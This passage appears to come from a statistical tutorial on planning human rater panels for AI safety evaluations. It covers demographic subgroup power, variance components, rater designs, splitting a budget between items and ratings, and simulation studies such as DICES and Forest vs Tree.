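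Very large samples have the opposite problem, because even tiny differences become statistically significant. In DIVE, a Generation Z rater gave a higher harm score than a Generation X rater with a probability of 0.503. This difference was significant at the 1% level, although 0.503 is almost the same as the 0.5 expected by chance. The corresponding probability for Black and White raters was 0.57.

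### Intersections of groups

Opinions may depend on combinations of characteristics, called intersections, such as being both young and Black. Each intersection needs its own raters. Crossing five ethnic groups with two genders and three age groups makes 30 cells. The 104 raters in DICES would average three or four per cell, and their actual distribution was uneven. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 Black raters from Generation Z but only two White millennials.

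Dividing raters by more characteristics quickly leaves many subgroups with few or no raters. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) counts annotators by gender, age, ethnicity, education and region together, after removing rare combinations. Of the 22 combinations it lists for women, 17 had fewer than five English-language annotators, including six with none. Merging small subgroups puts more raters in each group but can create a group that doesn't represent any clear population. Homan and colleagues combined four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who had not reported their race and one who had chosen "other" into a single group. They estimated that this group's odds of giving a verdict other than "safe" were 2.6 times those of White raters.

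DIVE recruited 23 to 25 people for each of its 30 demographic cells, enough to estimate how a group such as young Black women tends to rate images in general. But each rater saw only about 50 images, so each image has about one rating per cell, which is too few to estimate how that group would rate a particular image.

A harder task is to show that one gap differs from another, for example that Black and White women disagree more than Black and White men do. Statisticians call such a difference between differences an interaction. Suppose a panel of $N$ people has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men, and individual answers have standard deviation $\sigma$ (about 0.5 for an evenly split item). The overall race gap compares two halves of the panel, so its standard error is

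$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The interaction combines four averages, each from a quarter of the panel:

$$\sqrt{4\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The standard error of an interaction is twice that of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, adds that interactions are usually smaller and suggests half the size of the main effect as a reasonable guess. Detecting an interaction of that size takes 16 times the sample. A study with 80% power for the main effect would have 10% power for this interaction, and its statistically significant estimates of the interaction would on average be more than three times too large.

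The factor of 16 depends on the assumed effect size, as Gelman stresses in a 2023 post on the same argument. The table applies this reasoning to differences between racial groups on one item, with 80% power.

| Race gap among women | Race gap among men | Raters per cell | Total raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 15 points | 752 | 3,008 |
| 30 | 10 | 187 | 748 |
| 40 | 0 | 46 | 184 |
| 20 | −20 | 48 | 192 |

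In the first three rows the average gap is 20 points, which takes 190 raters to detect. The interaction takes about 16 times as many raters in the first row and 4 times as many in the second. In the third row it takes no more raters than the average gap, because the whole gap is among women. In the last row the gaps cancel, so a researcher who looked only at the average would find no gap. For this reason, *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types by whether an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses. One reader of Gelman's 2023 post suggested that, instead of guessing the interaction's size, researchers say that its confidence interval is at least twice as wide as the one for the main effect.

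Adding a second subgroup of the same size to an existing study often gives too little power to detect a difference between the two groups. Data Colada, a statistics blog, calculates that if the original study had 80% power and the effect is absent in the new subgroup, the power to detect the difference is 51%. If the effect is 70% smaller in the new subgroup instead of absent, a study that began with 100 people needs 800. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives similar figures for medicine, with the required sample rising from 664 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15 standard deviations.

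For a single DICES conversation, the difference between the race gap among women and the race gap among men has a margin of error of about 60 points. Averaging over many conversations reduces the error. Across all 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found evidence that the direction of the gender gap depends on race. East Asian women reported fewer safety problems than East Asian men, while White and South Asian women reported more than the men in their groups. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether the effects of age, gender and ethnicity varied between cultures, and found clear evidence only in the D3 dataset, which had the most ratings and the best balance within each culture. The null results in the other datasets are weak evidence that these effects don't vary between cultures.

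### Agreement within and between groups

Researchers can test whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders, instead of testing items one at a time. Prabhakaran and colleagues developed GRASP (Group Associations in Perspectives) to do this. They measure agreement within a group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between members and outsiders with a similar statistic that compares only pairs of one member and one outsider. The Group Association Index is the first measure divided by the second. A value of 1 means membership makes no difference to agreement, and a higher value means the group has a distinct shared perspective.

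The significance test for the index shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters but leaves each rater's answers together. It recalculates the index after each shuffle and counts how often the result is more extreme than the value from the real data. Keeping each rater's answers together preserves individual habits, so the test does not treat thousands of ratings from a few unusually strict people as independent observations.

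In DICES, neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result. White men had an index of 1.26 and chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. Asian women had an index of 0.54, so they agreed more with outsiders than with one another. Only two results for groups and intersections remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the index for the nine White men and the agreement of the 12 Latine women with everyone else. Black raters stood out on the lynching-tree conversation, but their index was 1.06 and not significant, as can happen when a group differs sharply on a few items and hardly at all on the rest.

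Studies with larger panels found more group differences. In D3, North America, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe all had significant indexes after correction, between 1.22 and 1.36. In DIVE, the index was 1.12 for Black raters and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) bases the figure for Black raters on agreement of 0.257 within the group and 0.230 with others. Both values are low, so Black raters also disagreed a great deal among themselves.

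A ratio of two small numbers can be large even when the difference between them is small. The highest index in D3, 2.23, is for raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries, whose agreement was 0.137 within the group and 0.061 with others. Prabhakaran and colleagues also rank characteristics by the highest index among their groups, and conclude from DICES that recruiters should prioritize race and gender over age. That ranking favors characteristics that divide the panel into many small groups, because small groups give noisy estimates and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be high.

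Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure how far ratings form separate peaks, and compare the peaks within a real group with those in random groups of the same size. They conclude that 20 raters per item are enough for a score averaged over a whole dataset. On a single item, 20 raters split equally between two groups give 80% power to detect a gap only if it is at least 53 points. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also warn against adding up ratings across comments before comparing groups, because if women find one comment toxic and men another, the combined ratings may show no difference.

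Across the eight datasets, Saakyan and colleagues found that age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how severely individual raters judged, so most of that variation is between members of the same group. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, randomly split the D3 raters into halves of about 2,150 to check how well such findings carry over to new people. Only about half of the effects that stood out appeared in both halves. Some of these depended on the wording of a comment as well as on the rater, which makes them harder to estimate than an overall difference between groups.

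### Choosing quotas

A quota is the number of raters a researcher sets out to recruit from each group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a panel that mirrors the population needs 1,900 people to include 95 from that group. A comparison between the group and everyone else is only as precise with 1,000 raters in those proportions (50 and 950) as with 190 raters split equally.

The table shows three ways to divide 400 raters, with margins of error at a 50% share. The last column assumes that the analyst weights the groups back to 5% and 95%.

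| Raters from the 5% group | Margin for that group | Margin for everyone else | Margin for the difference | Margin for the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (proportional) | ±21.9 points | ±5.0 | ±22.5 | ±4.9 |
| 100 (compromise) | ±9.8 | ±5.7 | ±11.3 | ±5.4 |
| 200 (equal) | ±6.9 | ±6.9 | ±9.8 | ±6.6 |

Increasing the small group from 20 to 100 raters halves the margin for the difference and adds only half a point to the margin for the population. Increasing it to 200 narrows the margin for the difference by another 1.5 points but widens the population margin by 1.2 points. Equal quotas of 200 are best when the study only compares the groups, and 100 raters is better when it also has to describe the population. Some survey researchers set quotas in proportion to the square root of each group's size, which would give the small group 75 raters.

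When a study has several groups, the comparisons planned in advance should determine how many raters to recruit from each. Five groups of 95 raters, 475 in total, are enough to detect a 20-point gap between any one pair of groups on a single item, before any correction for multiple tests. Dividing those groups further by age and gender is worthwhile only if the study will report results for the resulting subgroups, and most studies can't afford enough raters to do that for single items.

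The quotas also have to hold for each item, or for comparable sets of items. In a hate speech dataset, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu raters seemed to react differently to comments full of slang and misspellings, but this apparent group difference arose from which raters happened to rate which comments. Those comments had more Hindu raters than others did, and these raters tended to find them harmless.

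## When the same raters judge many items

The quotas above are for single items, where each rater answers once. To learn how a group rates a chatbot's replies in general, researchers usually have each rater judge many items. Twenty people who each judge 350 conversations produce 7,000 ratings, but if one of them is unusually strict, all 350 of that person's ratings lean towards "unsafe".

In an extreme case from *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), three Bangla speakers each scored, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight AI systems captured the emotion of 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. One rater's scores averaged 2.86, another's 3.31 and the third's 4.35. The overall average is 3.51, with a margin of error of 0.03 if the ratings are treated as independent. But the sample contains only three Bangla speakers, so the margin for Bangla speakers in general has to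 be calculated from their three averages. It is 1.9 points, nearly half the length of the scale.

### Rater effects, item effects and the residual

Let $y_{ri}$ be 1 if rater $r$ calls item $i$ unsafe and 0 if not. The standard model splits each answer into four parts:

$$y_{ri} = \mu + a_r + b_i + e_{ri}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average over all its members and all items of this kind. The rater effect $a_r$ is the rater's general strictness, and the item effect $b_i$ is how much worse than average the item seems to the group. The residual $e_{ri}$ is everything else, including the rater's particular reaction to that item and plain inconsistency. The model treats the three effects as independent, with variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, which statisticians call variance components. (For yes-or-no answers the model is an approximation, which the Bayesian models of a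 later section avoid by working on another scale.)

If all $R$ raters judge all $N$ items, the panel's average equals $\mu$ plus the average of $R$ rater effects, the average of $N$ item effects and the average of $RN$ residuals. Averaging independent effects divides their variance by their number, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{RN}.$$

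A researcher can reduce the first term only by adding raters, and the second only by adding items. The second term disappears if the researcher cares only about these $N$ items.

### The effective number of ratings

The rater intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the rater effect's share of the total variance, $\sigma_a^2/(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2)$. It is also the correlation between two ratings that one person gives to different items. If each rater judges $m$ items, every rating has $m-1$ others that share its rater, and the variance of the average grows by the design effect

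$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 350 items per rater and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1 + 349 × 0.2 = 70.8. The 7,000 ratings are then worth 7,000 / 70.8, or about 99 independent ones. At a 50% share the margin of error is 9.9 points, where the formula for independent ratings would give 1.2. (Several ratings of the same item also resemble one another. If that correlation is 0.2 as well, the 20 ratings per item add 19 × 0.2 to the design effect, and the effective sample falls to 94.)

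As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $R/\rho$, which is 100 in this example. The same 20 people would provide 71 effective ratings after rating ten items each and 93 after 50, so the last 300 items per person add six effective ratings in total.

If a researcher ignores the dependence, collecting more ratings from each rater makes the calculated interval more misleading, because the interval narrows while the error from the choice of raters stays the same. A nominal 95% interval contains the group's true average about three times in four with ten items per rater, but less than one time in five with 350.

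Uneven workloads reduce the effective sample further. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives the variance for any pattern of who rated what. In the design effect, $m$ becomes $\sum_r m_r^2 / \sum_r m_r$, where $m_r$ is the number of items that rater $r$ judged. This average gives more weight to raters who judged more items, and for Netflix's 100 million film ratings it was about 646 per customer. Suppose a crowdsourcing platform lets people rate as many items as they like, and five of the 20 raters supply 80% of the 7,000 ratings. The average rises from 350 to 915, and the effective sample drops from 99 to 38.

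A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for safety ratings. Homan and colleagues fitted a model with only rater and conversation effects to all 1,340 of their conversations. They report standard deviations of 2.33 for raters and 2.44 for conversations, which appear to be exponentiated, like the odds ratios in the same table. Taking logarithms gives 0.85 and 0.89. With a residual of 1, these values agree with their report that the two effects together explain 59% of the variance. Raters then account for about 28% of the variance on the model's underlying scale, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.18 for simple "unsafe or not" answers.

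Using the same raters for many items doesn't change the margin of error for a single item, because each person still judges that item once. But it makes the errors on different items correlated. If the panel is unusually strict, its estimates for dozens of items could all be off in the same direction.

### Measuring the parts in a pilot

Nobody knows the variance components of a new task in advance. Researchers in educational testing estimate them with a generalizability study, and then use a decision study to project how precise other designs would be. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, sets out the method, which for raters and items goes as follows:

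1. Have a small panel of $R_0$ raters judge all of $N_0$ items.
2. Calculate three mean squares. For raters, it is the variance of the raters' averages times $N_0$. For items, it is the variance of the items' averages times $R_0$. For the residual, subtract both kinds of average from the ratings, add the overall average back, and divide the sum of squares by $(R_0-1)(N_0-1)$.
3. Solve for the components:
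$$\hat\sigma_a^2=\frac{MS_{\text{rater}}-MS_{\text{res}}}{N_0},\quad \hat\sigma_b^2=\frac{MS_{\text{item}}-MS_{\text{res}}}{R_0},\quad \hat\sigma_e^2=MS_{\text{res}}.$$
4. Put the components into the variance formula with any other numbers of raters and items.

Suppose a pilot with 20 raters and 30 items gives mean squares of 1.65 for raters, 1.15 for items and 0.15 for the residual. The variance components are then 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, so $\rho$ is 0.2. The margin of error for the average over all such items is 13.0 points. Doubling the number of items would reduce it to 11.5 points, and doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 10.8.

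The pilot itself needs a fair number of raters. If strictness follows a normal curve, the 95% interval for the rater component runs from 0.03 to 0.11 with 20 raters. With five raters, it runs from 0.015 to 0.45, which is too wide to be useful for planning.

Which source of error matters most depends on the task. In an example Brennan invented, two raters mark three essays by each person in a writing test. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in people's average scores that reflects real differences between them, is 0.74. Doubling the number of raters would raise it to 0.78, and doubling the number of essays would raise it to 0.82, because a person's performance varies more between essay topics than raters' opinions of that person do.

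The emoji ratings came from too few raters. Sadab and Sakhawat wanted to rank the eight AI systems rather than estimate the average, and the three raters preferred different systems. The usual test found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of systems, but a test that treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters found none. They project that reaching a coefficient of 0.8 would take 27 raters, and that three raters would not be enough no matter how many sentences they rated.

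Even 27 looks too low. The systems' averages varied less than the raters' conflicting preferences would produce by chance, so Brennan's method would estimate the real variation between systems as zero. If the systems don't differ, a panel of any size would be unable to rank them.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same method to AI raters. On 141 safety items, differences between three AI judges contributed 44% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of the prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repetitions of every judgment would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. The extra gain is small because asking the same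 judge again doesn't correct for that judge's strictness. That reason also applies to human raters, although the figures don't.

### Crossed designs, batches and one item per rater

In a fully crossed design, such as DICES, every rater judges every item. In a batched design, the researcher divides the items into batches and gives each batch its own raters. In the third design, each rater judges only one item. The table compares the three designs for 350 items with 20 ratings each, or 7,000 ratings in total, using the components from the pilot example.

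| Design | Raters | Items per rater | Margin for the average over these 350 items | Margin for the average over all such items | Margin for the difference between two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 20 | 350 | ±9.8 points | ±10.1 | ±24 |
| Ten batches of 35 items | 200 | 35 | ±3.2 | ±4.0 | ±24 within a batch, ±28 between batches |
| One item per rater | 7,000 | 1 | ±1.0 | ±2.6 | ±28 |

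The margin for one typical item is about 20 points in all three designs. The batched design estimates the group's average far more precisely than the crossed one, and most of the improvement comes from going from 20 people to 200. The crossed design is better for comparing items, because a rater's strictness affects both items equally and cancels out.

The crossed design also lets the researcher estimate all three variance components and spot raters with odd habits. If each person judges only one item, nobody can tell a strict rater from one who disliked that item, so $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ cannot be estimated separately. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* describes this problem in medical training, where each student had different assessors and only three combined components could be estimated. A batched design can estimate the components separately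 within each batch if the raters in that batch judge the same items.

Comparisons between batches are risky. In the example, two batches of equally unsafe items would typically differ by about 7 points because different people rated them. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale in reviews of an AI agent's recorded work. Fortnightly batch alone explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. It proposes giving part of every batch to two raters and keeping at least one rater the same across all batches, so that the analyst can estimate strictness within batches before reporting any trend. This works only if each rater's strictness stays the same from batch to batch. Strictness also depended on the question. Reviewers differed on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but hardly at all on whether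 the video froze.

Many studies do not report which design they used. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of programs that summarize text, and only 26 fully described how raters were assigned. Without that description, readers cannot tell whether a study with 100 summaries and three ratings of each had three raters or 300.

Steen and Markert simulated evaluations of equally good summarization programs, with 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people rated everything, a standard test that ignored the raters' identities found a difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters in batches of five documents, the rate was about 8%. It reached 5% only when each rater judged one document and the analyst averaged the ratings of each document. They consider that design unrealistic because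 it requires recruiting and instructing so many people, and suggest averaging within each batch or using a model with rater effects.

They also found that, for the same total number of ratings, a study has more power to compare programs if each rater gets different documents than if several raters share them. For a group's average, the gain can be small. Twenty raters with 350 items each, none of them shared, would have a margin of 9.9 points instead of 10.1, because the number of raters limits the precision. Estimates for single items would be much less precise, since each item would have only one rating.

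### Resampling that keeps track of raters

Pandita and colleagues measured the effect of repeated raters on real data in May 2026. Their target was the comparison of two AI models, and earlier simulations of it, including those of Homan and colleagues, had treated the ratings of each item as independent of the rest. The new simulations use the resampling of items and raters described earlier, in three versions:

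- **Whole raters.** Draw raters from the full panel, so that each one brings their answers to all the chosen items. This requires a crossed dataset, so they used it only on DICES.
- **Fresh raters for each item.** Draw items, then draw raters separately for each item from the people who judged it. A strict person may turn up on one item and not on the next, so strictness averages out as it never would in a real panel.
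- **Batches.** Draw batches, then items and raters within each batch. This suits Stanford's toxicity dataset, in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20.

Each simulation drew a reference panel and two artificial "models". Model A was another draw of human ratings for the same items, and Model B was a further draw with 10% to 40% of the answers replaced by random ones. A good evaluation should therefore rank Model A above Model B. Pandita and colleagues ran this comparison at many budgets of up to 50,000 ratings, with up to 100 ratings per item. They scored the models on eight measures, including accuracy (how often the model's most common answer matches the panel's) and mean absolute error (the average gap between the model's answer shares and the panel's).

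The table gives the smallest budget at which A was significantly better than B. "Kept together" refers to whole raters for DICES and to batches for the toxicity data.

| Data and measure | 30% noise, fresh raters | 30% noise, kept together | 20% noise, fresh raters | 20% noise, kept together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | not reached |
| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
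| DICES, KL divergence | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, KL divergence | 500 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 2,500 |

At 30% noise, the DICES budgets look unchanged, but the p-values are higher with whole raters than with fresh raters. For accuracy at 5,000 ratings, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045. The best number of ratings per item for mean absolute error rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. On D3, which was tested only with fresh raters, mean absolute error needed 1,000 ratings at 100 per item, and accuracy needed 10,000.

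The variance formula predicts the direction of these results, and Owen's analysis supports the whole-rater method. Owen shows that resampling individual ratings understates the rater part of the variance by a factor of about $m$, while resampling raters and items separately slightly overstates the total variance.

The exact sizes are less certain. The simulated budgets went from 500 to 1,000 to 2,500, so an apparent fivefold increase could be from twofold to tenfold. The toxicity comments had five ratings each, so a draw of 20 "raters" for a comment reuses the same five people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that such oversampling is a poor substitute for a larger panel. The numbers of ratings per item that they found best are therefore weak evidence about what 20 or 100 different people would add.

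### Averages for demographic groups

Pandita and colleagues leave demographic subgroups to future work, but the variance formula also applies to a single group if $R$ is the number of raters in that group. When Homan and colleagues added race, gender, age and education to their model, the standard deviation between raters stayed between 0.81 and 0.90, so people within a group probably differ about as much as people in general.

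The 23 Black raters in DICES gave 8,050 ratings. If ratings by the same rater have a correlation of 0.18 and a third of verdicts are "unsafe", the margin of error for the group's average over conversations of this kind is about 8.4 points, compared with 1 point if the ratings were independent. Having the same raters judge another 350 conversations would reduce it only to 8.2 points, while adding 23 raters would reduce it to 6.1.

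Black and White raters in DICES judged the same conversations, so comparing their averages cancels the item effects unless the groups react differently to particular items. Even so, DICES has 80% power to detect a difference between the two averages only if it is at least 16 points. The smallest detectable difference for a single conversation was 37 points, so using 350 conversations reduced it by a little more than half. If the ratings were independent, it would have fallen to 2 points. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups' averages takes about 60 raters per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 240, however many items each rater judges.

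## Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

A budget of 2,000 ratings can cover 2,000 conversations with one rating each, or 25 conversations with 80 ratings each. Survey statisticians have a formula for the best split when estimating a population's average rating.

Suppose $N$ items get $K$ responses each, all from different people. (If people rate several items, the rater term from the variance formula comes on top, but it depends on the number of people and not on this split.) The true share that would answer "unsafe" varies between items with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and responses to the same item vary with average variance $\sigma_w^2$. Obtaining an item costs $c_{\text{item}}$ and each rating costs $c_{\text{rating}}$. Then

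$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{K}\right),\qquad \text{cost}=N\,(c_{\text{item}}+K\,c_{\text{rating}}).$$

The best $K$ makes the product of variance and cost as small as possible, and $N$ cancels out of that product. Only two of its terms depend on $K$. One, $K\sigma_b^2c_{\text{rating}}$, grows with $K$, and the other, $\sigma_w^2c_{\text{item}}/K$, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

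$$K=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{rating}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

The best number of responses per item increases with the cost of each item and with how much raters disagree about the same item. If items are free, the formula gives zero, so the best choice is the minimum of one response per item.

The variance ratio for DICES comes from a Dirichlet distribution that Pandita and colleagues fitted in *Forest vs Tree*. This distribution is a standard way to describe how a set of shares varies from item to item. It has one parameter per answer, here 5.22 for "safe", 0.86 for "unsure" and 2.75 for "unsafe". Dividing a parameter by the total of 8.83 gives the average share for that answer, which is 31% for "unsafe". The total equals $\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, so a large total means that items resemble one another. If a new conversation costs as much as ten ratings, the best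 $K$ is $\sqrt{10\times 8.83}$, or about 9. The toxicity data have a total of only 2.70 because opinion differs more from comment to comment, so the best $K$ at the same costs is about 5.

The table applies the DICES fit to a budget of 2,000 ratings. The third and fifth columns give the margins for the average "unsafe" share over all such conversations.

| Responses per item (K) | Items, if items are free | Margin for the average | Items, if each costs ten ratings | Margin for the average | Margin for one item at a 50% share |
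|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | ±2.0 points | 182 | ±6.7 | no useful estimate |
| 5 | 400 | ±2.4 | 133 | ±4.2 | ±44 |
| 9 | 222 | ±2.7 | 105 | ±4.0 | ±33 |
| 20 | 100 | ±3.5 | 67 | ±4.3 | ±22 |
| 80 | 25 | ±6.1 | 22 | ±6.5 | ±11 |

When adding a conversation costs as much as ten ratings, anything from 5 to 20 ratings per conversation gives nearly the same margin of error for the average, so a rough guess at the costs is good enough. Precise estimates for single conversations need more ratings on each, because the split that is best for the average leaves a margin of 33 points on any one conversation (last column).

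If a study needs averages for $G$ groups and every group rates the same items, the cost of each item is split across the groups. The same formula then gives $K_g$, the number of responses per item from each group, once $c_{\text{item}}$ is divided by $G$. With five groups and the DICES ratio, each item needs about 4 responses from each group, or about 21 in total, assuming that opinion varies as much within each group as it does in the whole panel.

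### Studies that favor one rating per item

Experiments on comparing AI systems by their average scores agree with the formula. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations. Fifteen systems translated 181 English documents into German and 13 translated them into Chinese, and three translators judged each translation. The researchers simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings. They then calculated how often a second study reproduced the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly in the first.

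For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per translation were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. Pairs of translators often ranked the systems differently on a single document but agreed much more over many documents. For Chinese, the rank correlation between two translators averaged 0.29 on single documents and 0.85 over all the documents they shared. Assigning all the translations of a document to the same person also made the results much more stable, roughly doubling the stability for German. The data can't show what ten or 50 ratings per translation would do, because no translation had more than three, and they cover only trained experts.

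Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, proved a related result for AI models that answer yes or no. Suppose the correct answer is whatever most of the crowd would say, and one person's label matches it with probability $q$, which is above 50%. Scoring two models against single labels shrinks the true gap in their accuracy by a factor of $2q-1$. Taking the majority of three labels makes the measured gap larger, but only by a factor of

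$$1+2q(1-q),$$

which is at most 1.5. Three labels per item also mean a third as many items, so the chance error grows by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73. The loss exceeds the gain.

This calculation is a heuristic, but the full proof covers any odd number of labels per item when the budget is large enough. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer and found that one label per item was always best. The exceptions they give include cases where items are expensive, as the two-stage formula would suggest, and cases where labeling errors systematically favor the worse model. The result is of little use for studying minority opinion, because sincere disagreement with the majority counts as error.

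Emotion labels show a similar pattern. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines how well a few known labels predict a panel's remaining labels. In three collections, a second label on the same item improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget evenly over items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them significantly.

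### Calculating power by simulation

The formulas for power given earlier work for shares and averages. No simple formula exists for most scores that compare a model's answers with a panel's, since the panel, the model and the choice of items all add chance error. Researchers can instead simulate the planned study many times. Wein, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *Follow the leader(board) with confidence*, built the simulator that most of this work uses. The procedure has these steps:

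1. Fit a response model to existing ratings. It describes how items differ from one another and how responses to the same item vary.
2. Draw $N$ imaginary items from it, with $K$ human responses to each. These are the "gold" ratings.
3. For an ideal model A, draw $K$ responses per item from the same distributions as the human responses.
4. For a worse model B, first change each item's distribution by an amount that depends on a setting $\epsilon$, then draw $K$ responses.
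5. Score A and B against the gold ratings and record the difference.
6. Mix the responses of A and B so that neither is better, and score them again. Many repetitions show which differences chance alone produces.
7. Calculate the p-value as the proportion of these chance differences that are at least as large as the difference from step 5, averaged over many simulated studies.

The researcher repeats this for other values of $N$ and $K$ and looks for the cheapest combination with an average p-value below 0.05. If the differences follow a normal curve, an average p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a power of about 75% in a one-sided test, so about a quarter of such studies would not reach significance. Calculating power directly takes a second layer of repetitions.

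Wein and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a single dataset of 1,000 items with five responses each gives a trustworthy p-value. They knew the true p-value because they could always simulate fresh data. When B was only slightly worse than A, keeping only the first response to each item gave a p-value that was off by 0.063, even with the best of the eight scores they tried. Resampling the items and keeping all five responses reduced the error to 0.002. An analyst who discards the extra responses could easily report the wrong conclusion.

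### Studies that favor many ratings per item

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan and colleagues used the simulator to choose $N$ and $K$. They fitted it to seven collections of numerical ratings, choosing the shape of each distribution by eye from histograms. Model B's average rating for each item was off by a random amount of up to $\epsilon$ in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. They concluded that 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common scores. With 1,000 items, they found that mean absolute error needed at least 25 responses per item, or 25,000 ratings in total.

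The table gives the smallest total number of ratings for which mean absolute error told A from B.

| Data | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech comments | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Toxicity comments | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Amazon reviews | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Tweets on US politics and COVID-19 | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
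| Misogyny in Arabic tweets | 4,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Tweets on Brexit | 10,000 | 100,000 | not reached |

The best $K$ was always 50 or 100, except for the hate speech comments. For example, the 2,000 ratings for the toxicity comments at $\epsilon=0.1$ consisted of 100 ratings on each of 20 comments.

This preference for large panels comes from the noise floor, the distance between two sets of responses that is due to chance alone. Suppose model A is perfect and model B is off by $\delta$. If chance puts a typical distance of $s$ between A's average for an item and the panel's, B's typical distance from the panel is $\sqrt{s^2+\delta^2}$. When $s$ is 0.20 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the two distances are 0.200 and 0.206, which are very hard to tell apart. Collecting sixteen times as many responses per item would reduce $s$ to 0.05, and the distances would be 0.050 and 0.071.

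The same budget would then cover only a sixteenth of the items, but each item's score would have a quarter of the chance error. The average over items would therefore have about the same chance error as before, while the gap to be detected would be more than three times as large. Once $s$ is well below $\delta$, more responses per item add little, and the shortage of items starts to make the gap harder to detect. For the toxicity comments, adding responses stopped helping somewhere before 500 per item.

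Average scores such as Riley's don't have this problem, because their chance errors tend to cancel out.

### A budget of 1,000 ratings

*Forest vs Tree* extends the simulator to answers in categories, such as "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". Pandita and colleagues drew the gold ratings and model A's answers from the fitted Dirichlet distributions. They drew model B's answers from a mix of the fitted distributions and random ones. Their main results use $\epsilon=0.3$, which gives the random distributions a weight of 30%. They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 responses per item. The table shows the smallest budget that reached significance and the $K$ with the lowest p-value at that budget.

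| Data | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: K | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: K | Items this leaves for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one score, usually with more than ten responses per item. Based on these results, Korn and Welty recommend using more than ten raters, or more items instead when the score is accuracy. Accuracy compares only the most common answers. It mostly favored a $K$ of one or two because, with many responses per item, B's most common answer is usually the same as A's despite B's faults, and there are fewer items on which the two could differ.

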